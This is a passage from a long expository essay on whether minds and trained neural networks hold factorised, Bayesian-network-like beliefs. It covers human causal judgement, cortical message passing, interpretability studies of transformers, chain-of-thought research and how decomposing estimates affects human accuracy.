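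For about 70% of the students, the best-fitting model was one of two that also represent unseen background conditions. Suppose someone cooks bacon, the smoke alarm goes off and the neighbours complain. These models first infer why the bacon set off the alarm, for instance because no draught carried the smoke away. They then keep some of that conclusion when predicting what would have happened if events had gone differently. One of the two also samples with a short random walk, but through the background conditions, so sampling may still be part of the explanation. However, no model captured the full range of the students' answers.

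### Rebuilding the ship at sea

People also have to learn the network itself. Four variables allow 543 possible networks and five allow 29,281, so a learner can't keep a probability for each. *Formalizing Neurath's ship* (Neil Bramley and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people hold a single network in mind and, as evidence comes in, reconsider one link at a time while leaving the others as they are. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time.

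In three experiments, participants worked out the links in small causal systems by intervening on the variables and watching what happened. Their guesses supported this account, since people tended to revise the model they already had instead of weighing all the alternatives afresh. The idea of making small changes also inspired the mutation sampler, in which the person changes one imagined fact at a time.

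This kind of learning takes little computation, but unlike a full Bayesian update, it can get stuck on a wrong model. Suppose a learner believes that A causes C directly, when A actually causes B and B causes C. As long as the link from A to C seems to explain the data, a link from B to C may appear unnecessary. The learner might have to change both links to improve the model, and neither change looks worthwhile alone. A person who keeps only one network also has no record of how close another came to being chosen, which makes it harder to know when to reconsider.

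### Whether the errors count against factorised cognition

The errors refute the simplest version of the modelling claim, that people's judgements match the exact output of the network an experimenter has taught them. People could still store such a network, because a short walk through a correct one produces similar errors. But a defender of this view could attribute any mistake to some shortcut. Isaac Davis (not the Davis of the mutation sampler) objects that researchers often fix the mental representation in advance and adjust only the algorithm. People may instead change how they represent a problem to suit the task, in which case an error could come from either the representation or the algorithm.

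If limited resources explain people's errors, people should do better with more time, experience or motivation. The evidence for this is mixed. Money and experience didn't remove the errors in Rottman and Hastie's study, although switching to numerical scales reduced them. Extra time had no effect on the same errors in the study by Kolvoort and colleagues. If that result holds up with a wider range of deadlines, the errors probably come from something other than stopping early, such as the rich-get-richer principle.

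To count against both the exact and the bounded versions, an experiment would have to show that people's judgements ignore how things are connected. Suppose two groups see the same data about three variables. One group learns that the middle variable causes the other two, and the other learns that those two cause the middle one. If both groups gave the same answers about what would happen if someone changed the middle variable, even with plenty of time and practice, a store of associations would explain their judgements better than a network. So far the evidence points the other way. Rehder notes that people's judgements depend on the direction of causation, and that they know intervening on something alters its effects but not its causes.

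Many ways of storing causal knowledge remain possible. A small network fitted to someone's answers may describe them well without resembling anything in the person's head. Dettki and colleagues found that such networks also closely described most language models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models contain a node for each variable.

### Messages between areas of the cortex

Several neuroscientists have proposed that brains directly implement something like Pearl's algorithm. In 2003, Tai Sing Lee and David Mumford suggested that areas of the visual cortex pass messages up and down a hierarchy, in which lower areas respond to small features such as edges and higher areas respond to larger shapes. In their proposal, a lower area sends up evidence about what the eyes see, much like a likelihood message, and a higher area sends down expectations, much like the probability message from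 a parent to its child.

Their theory fits some observations about illusory contours. When three black discs have missing wedges that line up, people see the edges of a white triangle even where the page is blank. In recordings from monkeys, some cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to these illusory edges, but later than cells in V2, the next area up. One would expect this delay if V2 inferred the longer edge and sent the result back to V1.

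In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009), Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins assigned the calculations for belief propagation in a hierarchical model to particular layers of cells in the cortex. Their proposal is specific enough that anatomists can check whether the required connections exist. They also used the resulting circuit to model illusory contours.

Karl Friston and colleagues base their theory on free energy. If *s* is a possible state of the world, *o* is what the agent observes, and q(s) is its approximate belief in *s*, the free energy is:

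F = sum over s of q(s) × ln(q(s) / P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

The sum is the relative entropy between the approximate beliefs and the exact ones. The last term doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so changing them to reduce *F* brings them closer to the exact ones. The agent can do this without knowing the exact beliefs, because *F* can also be written in terms of the joint probability P(s, o), which its model supplies. Many versions of the theory use a mean-field approximation for this. In many of Friston's accounts of the cortex, signals from lower to higher areas carry the differences between the higher area's predictions and what the lower area detected.

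All these theories have information flowing in both directions, and anatomy supports that. A delayed response in V1 is evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show whether the feedback carries probabilities, prediction errors or just a signal to pay attention. It therefore can't favour belief propagation over other theories with feedback.

A network of neurons may also reason about causes without anything like a node for each variable. Triplett and Kay (2026), in *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment*, trained simulated neural networks to answer questions such as "does A cause B?" from observations of three variables switching on and off. The networks were right 95% of the time. Their most common mistakes were in chains, where A causes C only through B. They tended to identify A as a direct cause of C, as people sometimes do.

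Triplett and Kay trained the networks on only one question for each series of observations. When they later replayed the same series once for each of the six possible questions, the answers together described the whole causal graph accurately. They describe this as an implicit belief about the graph. But each network received its question along with the observations, so a single run shows only its answer about one link, and the network may never have represented all the links at once.

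In the networks, each question set up its own line of stable states, from "false" to "true". Observations pushed the activity towards "true" if they supported the link and towards "false" if they contradicted it. The networks therefore accumulated evidence about causes in a way that didn't much resemble Pearl's messages. Triplett and Kay had no brain recordings, so their mechanism is a hypothesis for neuroscientists to test.

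### Evidence that goes round in circles

Belief propagation works only if each message leaves out whatever came from its recipient. A brain that used it would need a way to do this, and Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed in 2013 that inhibitory neurons provide one. When an area sends a signal up the hierarchy and the higher area sends a signal back, inhibition cancels the part that only repeats the original. If inhibition is too weak, the brain counts the same information repeatedly. Jardri and Denève call this circular inference and suggest that it contributes to the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia.

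For example, suppose someone alone at home thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone is talking nearby. They then hear a faint noise that is twice as likely if somebody is talking, which should raise the probability to 18%. If the brain counts the noise five times, the odds double five times and the probability reaches 78%, so the person may become convinced that they have heard a voice. The brain can also count an expectation more than once, which makes the person too sure of what they already believed and leads them to treat the belief as if their senses had confirmed it.

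Jardri, Denève and two colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (2017). Patients and healthy volunteers judged which of two lakes a fish had come from, using information about which lake the fisherman preferred (the expectation) and how common that kind of fish was in each lake (the evidence). The researchers varied the two independently to estimate how heavily each person relied on each, and whether expectation and evidence had contaminated each other.

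Simple Bayesian inference didn't explain either group's answers, and a model with circular inference fitted best. The patients overcounted the evidence more than the volunteers did, and the patients who overcounted it most tended to have worse hallucinations and delusions. Overcounting expectations was associated with negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and lack of motivation.

This result is more distinctive than a delayed response in V1 because the theory links a particular failure of message passing to a particular pattern of judgement. But the researchers measured people's confidence in their judgements about fish, not the signals between their neurons. Double counting can also happen without belief propagation. Someone who keeps returning to the same worrying noise, forgetting that they have already taken it into account, would also become overconfident. The volunteers' answers showed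 some circularity too, so any mechanism the brain has for preventing it is imperfect even in healthy people.

### Boundaries in the model and in the world

A network can describe someone's behaviour well without its features being features of the person. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues warn against confusing the two in the literature on free energy. A Markov blanket is the set of variables that separates one variable from the rest of its network. For the burglary, it consists of the alarm and the earthquake.

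Friston and others have used Markov blankets to argue about where a mind ends and the world begins, what separates a living thing from its surroundings, and whether the Earth's climate system regulates itself as an organism does. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that these writers have changed the term's meaning. They use "Pearl blanket" for the original notion, a property of someone's model, and "Friston blanket" for the newer one, which is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the one between an animal and its environment.

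In the burglar alarm example, the burglary's Markov blanket depends on which variables the modeller chooses and doesn't correspond to any physical wall. If the modeller leaves out earthquakes and absorbs their effect into the alarm's other causes, the blanket shrinks to the alarm alone, even though nothing about the house has changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues object to the claim that an animal *is* a model, with a Markov blanket as its boundary, as if this followed from the mathematics. The claim requires extra assumptions about what the world is like, and those assumptions need their own defence. Their objection doesn't extend to researchers using Bayesian networks to describe behaviour, or to the hypothesis that an animal has such a model of its environment and uses it to make inferences.

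The modelling claim requires only that a person has a factorised model of the world, which is an ordinary hypothesis about what their brain stores and does. But it would be a mistake to infer that two areas of the cortex represent variables that are conditionally independent in the outside world just because the areas are conditionally independent given a third in a scientist's statistics. To test whether the cortex uses belief propagation, researchers would have to identify what the activity in each area represents, then change the evidence reaching a lower area while holding everything else steady. If the cortex does use belief propagation, the higher area's belief should change, but its message back to that lower area should not.

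## Whether trained neural networks keep factored beliefs

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and choose the process that generates its training data, which allows tests that neuroscientists can't run on a cortex. They can design a process with known hidden parts and calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian observer would believe after each observation. They can then train a network on data from that process and look for those beliefs inside it.

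Most of this work uses transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. At every position in the sequence it holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP does further calculations at each position separately. The numbers are among the network's activations, which change with the input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends.

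Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This procedure is defined without reference to hidden states or beliefs about them.

### Beliefs in the activations

Many of the experiments use the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, and otherwise stays put. It then produces a token, usually the one that matches its current state. Someone who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state. Their belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers specify it, and every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that follow from all possible sequences form a fractal within that triangle.

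*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that trained transformers represent belief states linearly, so a researcher can recover each probability as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

An ideal observer works out each new belief from the previous one and the latest token, but attention handles all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how small transformers trained on Mess3 get round this. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each token so far:

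belief ≈ starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

Each further step multiplies the correction for a token by 1 − 3*x*. If *x* is 0.15, the correction falls to 55% of its original size after one step and to 5% after five.

Adding corrections separately gives a different result from applying Bayes' rule. Suppose *x* is 0.15 and each state produces its own token 60% of the time. After a long run of the same token, the sum gives the matching state a probability of 0.93, while the exact figure is 0.82. The MLP corrects most of this error by stretching and compressing the pattern that attention has built, so that it closely matches the exact beliefs.

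If *x* is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative, because the process is more likely to leave a state than to stay for another step. A token therefore counts for a state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one unit of the attention step) can't produce this alternation. As Piotrowski and colleagues predicted, transformers with one head did worse on these processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

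This is the most direct evidence so far on how a transformer computes its beliefs, although it comes from small networks and one family of processes. In Pearl's method, an agent revises its previous belief and can forget the old tokens, whereas these transformers go back to all the old tokens at every position.

### Ten dimensions or 242

Mess3 has only one part. If a world has several, a network could hold one belief about all of them jointly or a separate belief about each. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out how to tell the two apart by counting dimensions, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If *N* parts have *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ hidden states, the counts are:

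joint: *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ − 1

separate: (*d*₁ − 1) + (*d*₂ − 1) + … + (*d*ₙ − 1)

With three states per part, the joint belief needs 3^*N* − 1 dimensions and the separate beliefs need 2*N*.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts stay conditionally independent given the observations. An agent that starts with independent beliefs about the parts can then update each one on its own. Boyen and Koller had to discard the dependencies between parts after every step to keep the beliefs separate, but no such approximation is needed in this case.

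Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, with three possible symbols each, and the other two had four each. At every step they replaced the five symbols with a single token, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The network might receive token 347, with no sign that it stood for five symbols.

All five processes have three-dimensional hidden states, so a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions and separate beliefs vary in 10 in total. Activations always vary slightly in extra directions, so the researchers counted only the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. Exact joint beliefs would need 135 directions and separate ones 10. The network's activations needed about 100 at the start of training and 11 at the end. Linear regression on the activations recovered the correct belief about each of the five processes,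 and the directions for different processes were close to perpendicular.

The main network had only 120 numbers at each position, so it couldn't have represented a joint belief in its full 242 dimensions. Networks with 480 numbers could have, but they also kept the beliefs separate. Networks trained on a chain of processes, in which each process responded to the symbols of the earlier ones, did the same. Recurrent networks, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next, showed the same tendency, though less cleanly at larger sizes.

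The way transformers produce predictions may be part of the explanation. The last step treats weighted sums of the activations as logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a constant. If the five processes are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of five logarithms, one for each symbol. The last step can therefore produce this sum by adding a separate contribution for each symbol.

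### When the parts are no longer independent

A network might keep its beliefs separate only because it loses nothing by doing so. To test this, Shai and colleagues sometimes replaced the true token with a random one, which makes the parts dependent on each other even though the processes never interact.

For example, suppose a sensor reports whether it is raining and whether a road is busy. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and one report in five is random. If the sensor reports rain and a busy road, each is true with probability 0.90, and both are true with probability 0.85. Separate beliefs would give 0.81 for both. The two are linked because both depend on whether the report was random.

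At every noise level, the networks' activations shrank within a few hundred training steps to about ten dimensions, the number needed to represent the separate beliefs. When a fifth of the tokens were random, the activations stayed close to that form. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions later in training, recovering some of the lost information. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, which only sustained pressure from prediction errors overcomes.

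The networks may not have a specific preference for factoring. Networks often learn the simplest useful patterns first, and knowing about each part separately may provide most of the improvement in prediction, with the dependence between parts adding a little more. Even in the experiment without noise, the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the separate beliefs required. To test for a preference for factoring, researchers would need to train a network on a process where some joint belief is as simple and useful as the separate ones, and see which it learns first.

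### Agents that respond to one another

Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, ask when a complicated process can be split into smaller modules that feed into one another. They describe each module as a transducer, a machine that has memory and turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. In one example, an agent moves around a grid, and separate modules track its horizontal and vertical positions. On a 20 by 20 grid, a belief about the whole position takes 399 numbers, while separate beliefs about row and column take 38 in total. Each module can also update its beliefs using only the inputs and outputs relevant to it.

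Boyd and colleagues' modules can influence one another in only one direction. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to agents that keep responding to each other. They prove that any two streams of data can be described as two agents in such a loop. Being able to split a process into agents therefore means little unless small agents are enough, since each agent might need to remember the entire history. The chain rule has the same limitation, because it works for any joint distribution.

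When they are, an observer who sees everything both agents do can keep a separate belief about each without losing information. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on the behaviour of two simple agents and recovered the ideal belief about each from the activations. The recovered values accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in the ideal beliefs (an R² of at least 0.992).

R² can be high even without any learning. In a version of the experiment where the two agents swapped roles, the same method reached an R² of at least 0.83 on an untrained network. The sequences had only eight tokens, and even random weights preserve a good deal of information about them. Training then reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, which is better evidence than a high R² that the network had learned these beliefs.

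The researchers also edited the network's activations, replacing its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and leaving its belief about the other agent unchanged. They then compared the network's prediction with that of an ideal observer holding the same combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal observer's. Inserting a belief partway between the old and new ones moved the prediction partway too.

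The edits worked less well in loops that included another type of agent. They closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, and in a fourth they moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

They also made their edits after the last layer, when the network only had to convert its activations into probabilities. The results therefore show that its predictions depend on separate beliefs, but not that the earlier layers update those beliefs separately.

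The benefit of separate beliefs grew quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", each agent passed its output to the next. With five agents, a joint belief has 59,048 dimensions and separate beliefs have 40. Ehrlich and colleagues again counted the directions that account for 95% of the variation. Joint beliefs would need 19 directions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. Separate beliefs would need far fewer, and the networks' count was within one of that lower number in all three cases.

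Hiding some of the observations removed much of the advantage. An observer who sees both agents' moves can update its belief about each agent from what that agent received and did. If one agent's moves are hidden, the observer has to guess them, and each guess links its beliefs about the two agents. In the process built to show this, the ideal beliefs went from 8 dimensions to about 22, even though the observer had less information. Trained networks went from an average of 16 to about 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. The networks that saw everything already used about twice as many dimensions as separate beliefs require, so the match with theory was looser here than in the telephone game.

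### A theorem that holds for any weights

Greg Coppola makes a much broader claim in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, covering every transformer whose MLPs use the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. He proves that each layer of such a transformer carries out one round of weighted loopy belief propagation, whatever its weights, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. In the proof, each token position is a node, the attention weights give the links, and the MLP's weights determine how a node combines what it receives from two neighbours.

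The theorem applies just as well to a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. It therefore can't show that a network's "beliefs" correspond to anything in the world. The rule for combining two probabilities, *m*₀ and *m*₁, is:

new belief = sigmoid(*w*₀ × log-odds of *m*₀ + *w*₁ × log-odds of *m*₁ + *b*)

Suppose two independent pieces of evidence each give rain a probability of 0.8, and rain and no rain were equally probable beforehand. With both weights equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0, the formula gives 0.94, as Bayes' rule requires. Changing both weights to −1 still counts as weighted belief propagation under the theorem, but the formula then gives 0.06, so stronger evidence for rain makes the network more confident that it is dry.

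The theorem also uses a looser form of belief propagation than Pearl's. Each node collects its neighbours' current beliefs without first removing what the node itself contributed to them, a step Pearl needed to prevent double counting. Because attention depends on the input, the links can also change from one text to the next, whereas an agent's beliefs about rain and wet pavements should keep the same structure whatever it reads.

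Coppola describes the proof as definitional, since it builds the graph to match the transformer's calculations, but denies that this makes the result trivial. Nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation, so the fact that their two steps correspond to gathering messages and updating beliefs is informative. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem as a description of the architecture, but it doesn't support the modelling claim, which is about what particular minds have stored.

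Another theorem in the paper shows that, for any explicitly specified graphical model, suitable weights make a transformer carry out exact belief propagation, which gives the right answer if the graph is a tree. A further theorem shows that a sigmoid transformer that always gives exact answers on such a graph must have weights of this kind. Together they establish that a transformer can hold and update factorised beliefs, but they leave open whether ordinary training leads to such weights.

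Coppola tested this with a network of about 5,000 weights and 20,000 small graphs, each with two variables joined by one table. On graphs outside the training set, the network's probabilities were off by less than 0.001 on average. But Coppola supplied the table for each graph as input and trained the network on the correct answers. A language model receives neither, and has to find the variables itself. The network also used a function other than the sigmoid, so, as Coppola accepts, its internal calculations needn't match those of belief propagation.

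### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often produces the opposite of factored knowledge. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Knowledge is fractured if a network stores the same idea several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. For example, a network that draws people might change the trees in the background whenever someone adjusts a person's hair colour.

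Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network generates each image by taking the position of a point and giving its colour, so researchers can display what every unit does as a separate picture. In the skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing one weight makes the mouth wider or narrower, and changing another makes the skull wink.

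Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The network learned to do so, but its units were disorganised, and symmetry didn't appear until the final layer. Changing single weights distorted the image in ways that made no sense for a skull.

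The second network was trained on a single picture and could get every point right by learning the two halves separately, so its training did little to encourage it to learn the symmetry. But Picbreeder's users chose among variations of each image over many generations, which favours networks that vary in sensible ways. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, the five processes kept producing new combinations, so a network that learned about each process once could constantly reuse that knowledge. Both results could be right, because networks may factor what appears in many combinations during training and patch together what appears rarely. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training data are sparse.

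The two groups also measure different things. Suppose a network had one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples, and both recorded their answers in the same place. Its knowledge of counting would be fractured, but someone counting dimensions would find only one number there. Shai and colleagues' result is strong evidence about how their networks store beliefs, but much weaker evidence that each belief comes from a single, reusable mechanism.

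Kumar and colleagues take their language-model evidence from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine each time. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on what it was counting, but the answers alone don't show whether it had two mechanisms for adding or one that the animal words disrupted. They acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer in larger models, but point out that the second skull network was disorganised inside even though it made no mistakes.

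### From small networks to language models

Shai and colleagues expect the largest models to be under extreme pressure to factor, because they have so much to represent in a limited space. A network with 10,000 numbers at each position has enough dimensions for a full joint belief about at most eight three-state parts, or for separate beliefs about 5,000 such parts. This is a good reason to doubt that large models store enormous joint beliefs in full. But a model could also save space by ignoring much of the world, or by compressing its beliefs in a way that doesn't follow the world's parts.

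Language also differs from the test processes in that text leaves most things out. In the experiment with 432 tokens, every token revealed a symbol from every part of the world. A news report may describe what one negotiator did and leave the reader to guess how the other responded, much like the experiment in which Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's moves. Exact beliefs about the people and events behind a text will therefore often be entangled, and a model that kept them separate would lose information. The results with random tokens suggest that a model might still keep them separate if the loss were small.

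Transformers may not need complete belief states. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so ordinary training doesn't force it to keep a running summary of everything relevant. For example, a novel might mention on page 3 that a character is left-handed, and this might not matter until page 300. A complete belief state would carry the fact through every page in between, but a transformer with the whole novel in its input can look back to page 3 when it needs the fact.

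The processes that Shai and colleagues used couldn't reveal this difference. In all five, the probabilities an observer gives to the next token determine its belief about the hidden state, so a network that predicts the next token well must already represent equivalent information. Testing whether transformers keep beliefs they don't yet need would require a process in which some hidden fact affects later tokens but not the next one.

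Teoh and colleagues propose adding a second training goal, making each of the network's final-layer states predictable from the previous state and the latest token. They prove that a network that fully achieved both goals would have exact belief states. In their experiments on world modelling, reasoning, planning and language, adding this goal improved accuracy and made the networks' internal states more compact, which suggests that ordinary training leaves room for improvement. However, the added goal doesn't require those states to be factored.

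Some evidence suggests that language models keep some beliefs separate. Ehrlich and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, who used the activations of language models to recover what a story's main character believes and, separately, what someone who knew the whole story would believe. The two beliefs can conflict, as when a character looks for keys that somebody else has moved. Tracking both is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than dividing a whole model of the world into parts.

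To run their tests on a language model, Ehrlich and colleagues would need to find its beliefs without knowing in advance what they should be. In every experiment with artificial processes, the researchers could calculate the right belief and then search for it, but nobody can do that for everything a language model reads about. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest starting with sparse dictionary learning, which approximates a network's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns from a large learned set. If a model keeps separate beliefs, each may take up several dimensions, as even the belief about a single Mess3 process does. Shai and colleagues therefore think researchers will need new tools to find groups of directions that belong together, without knowing in advance what the directions represent.

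## Whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer

A reasoner can also split up a question deliberately. Someone who wants to know how likely a new restaurant is to survive its first year can guess a number at once, or first consider the rent, the competition and the owner's savings. Considering these factors adds no new information, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the guess.

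### Variables never seen together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) suggest in *Why think step by step?* that breaking a question into parts helps because people learn about the world in small, overlapping pieces. Suppose an agent has often seen rain together with wet pavements, and wet pavements together with slips, but has never recorded rain and slips on the same occasion. If it estimates the chance of a slip on a rainy day directly, it can use little besides the overall frequency of slips, 0.037. If it instead weights the chances of slipping on wet and dry pavements by how likely each is in rain, it gets the correct answer, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091.

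To test this idea, they built random Bayesian networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each of ten networks. Each sample gave the values of one variable and some of its near neighbours in the network. In each network they also picked 25 pairs of variables that had no direct link but were still informative about each other, and never let both members of a pair appear in the same sample. After training, they obtained the probability of one member given the other in four ways:

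- The model answered directly.
- The model first filled in values for the variables that separate the two.
- The model first filled in values for whichever variables it chose.
- The model first filled in values for irrelevant variables.

Relevant intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate, but irrelevant ones didn't. Models that chose their own variables did about as well as models that were given the ideal ones. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training.

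The benefit of intermediate steps depended on the training data. When the samples contained variables that were neighbours in a different network, variables that appeared together seldom influenced each other, so the models had no reliable links to chain together and the steps didn't help. The steps also made little difference when each sample contained nearly all the variables. A model trained on complete samples, including the test pairs, needed over three times as much training before its direct answers were as accurate as those of a locally trained model that reasoned in steps.

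These models used local knowledge through a form of sampling, not by passing messages in Pearl's sense. They generated particular values for the intermediate variables, and Prystawski and colleagues averaged the answers over ten attempts. The experiment shows that reasoning in steps can connect things learned separately, in a world that the researchers designed to have local structure.

### Longer chains and shuffled reasoning

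In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) found a similar effect with fragments of a causal graph. Their transformers could combine fragments that had never appeared together in training, provided the prompt included a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives an arithmetic example, in which a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26 by reducing it to those operations.

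Breaking a question into steps helps more in some tasks than in others. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses a simple reasoner that counts the outcomes in the examples it has seen and picks the most common one. The number of examples it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin in probability between the right answer and its nearest rival. Suppose there are two possible states, and each step leads to the right one with probability 0.9. The margin is 0.8 for a single step but only 0.8^6, or 0.26, over six steps, so a reasoner that looks only at final outcomes needs roughly nine times as many examples as one learning a single step. If all six steps follow the same rule, each worked example contains six instances of that rule, which further reduces the number needed. If the steps follow different rules, this second saving is lost, and the whole advantage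 can be lost too.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, cast doubt on whether language models follow a chain of reasoning when they read one. They had one model write its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, then gave that reasoning to a model that had to answer them. In one set of 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, and even shuffling all the words left it at 69.6%. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit.

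But the shuffled text still contained the result of every intermediate step. Someone who reads "the capital of France is Paris" and "Paris has an oceanic climate" in either order can answer a question about the climate of France's capital. The order may matter more to the model writing the steps, which has to produce each result before using it. Wang and Wei didn't vary how the reasoning was written.

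### When splitting an estimate helps people

In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon compared people who estimated unfamiliar quantities directly with people who estimated the components and combined them. Splitting the problem gave more accurate answers, especially when people knew little about the quantity. Donald MacGregor and Armstrong ran another study in 1994 with 280 participants. Multiplying component estimates improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made answers worse for other quantities.

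Suppose someone splits a quantity into four factors and typically gets each one wrong by a factor of two. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4, instead of the 16 that would result if every error went the same way. This is much better than a direct guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that would be within 50%.

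Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer studied the corresponding problem for probabilities in 1988, treating each judgement as containing some random error. They looked at estimates that average over several conditions, like the gambler's estimate of Mudrunner's chances. For example, a farmer might consider a wet summer and a dry one, each with a probability of 0.5, when judging the chance of a good harvest. Suppose every judgement the farmer makes has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent:

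| Chance of a good harvest in a wet summer | In a dry summer | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 points |

In the first case, splitting the question gives a smaller error than a direct judgement, which is off by 10 points. In the second, splitting gives a slightly larger error than the direct judgement because the answer depends heavily on the farmer's uncertain judgement about the weather. Good weather statistics would reduce the error from splitting to about 7 points in both cases. Splitting a question therefore helps most when the person knows the parts better than the whole. It doesn't reduce an error that all the judgements share, such as a farmer's general optimism.

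### Unpacking a possibility

The way someone describes the parts can itself change the answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. In their support theory, each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

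Unpacking a description into more specific possibilities usually makes people judge it more likely, because it reminds them of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. In one study, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

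Unpacking natural causes of death into specific causes raised people's total estimate, bringing it closer to the truth, since natural causes account for over 90% of American deaths. But unpacking unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and others also raised their total, which made it less accurate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability if the examples are untypical.

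A Bayesian network requires the probabilities of a variable's possible values to add up to 1, but this doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two possibilities have support of 60 and 40, so the first has a judged probability of 0.60. If unpacking the first raises its support to 75, rescaling gives it a probability of 75/115, or about 0.65. The probabilities still add up to 1, but the first one rose only because the question was worded differently.

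### Six steps at 80 per cent

When an outcome requires several things to happen, small errors in the parts can compound. Suppose a company's new product must pass six stages before it goes on sale, including funding, design and safety approval. A consultant gives each stage a probability of 0.8 and multiplies them to get 0.8^6, or 0.26. If the right figure for each stage were 0.7, the answer would be 0.12, and at 0.9 it would be 0.53, so an error of 0.1 in each judgement can change the result by a factor of about two.

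The stages may also depend on each other. Suppose half of all such companies are well run and pass each stage with probability 0.95, while the rest pass each stage with probability 0.65. The average for each stage is still 0.8, but the probability of passing all six is:

(0.95^6 + 0.65^6) / 2 = 0.41

The consultant assumed the stages were independent and got 0.26. The chain rule requires the probability of passing each stage given success in all the earlier ones. Those probabilities are 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91. They rise because each success is further evidence that the company is well run. People may find it hard to adjust for this in their heads. It is easier to add a hidden variable for management quality and work out the answer separately for each kind of company.

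The consultant may also have left out other routes to the market, such as selling the design to a larger firm. People tend to judge an outcome less likely when they list the steps it requires, and more likely when they list the different ways it could happen. Two careful people who split the same question in these two ways could reach very different probabilities.

### Prompts that ask for parts

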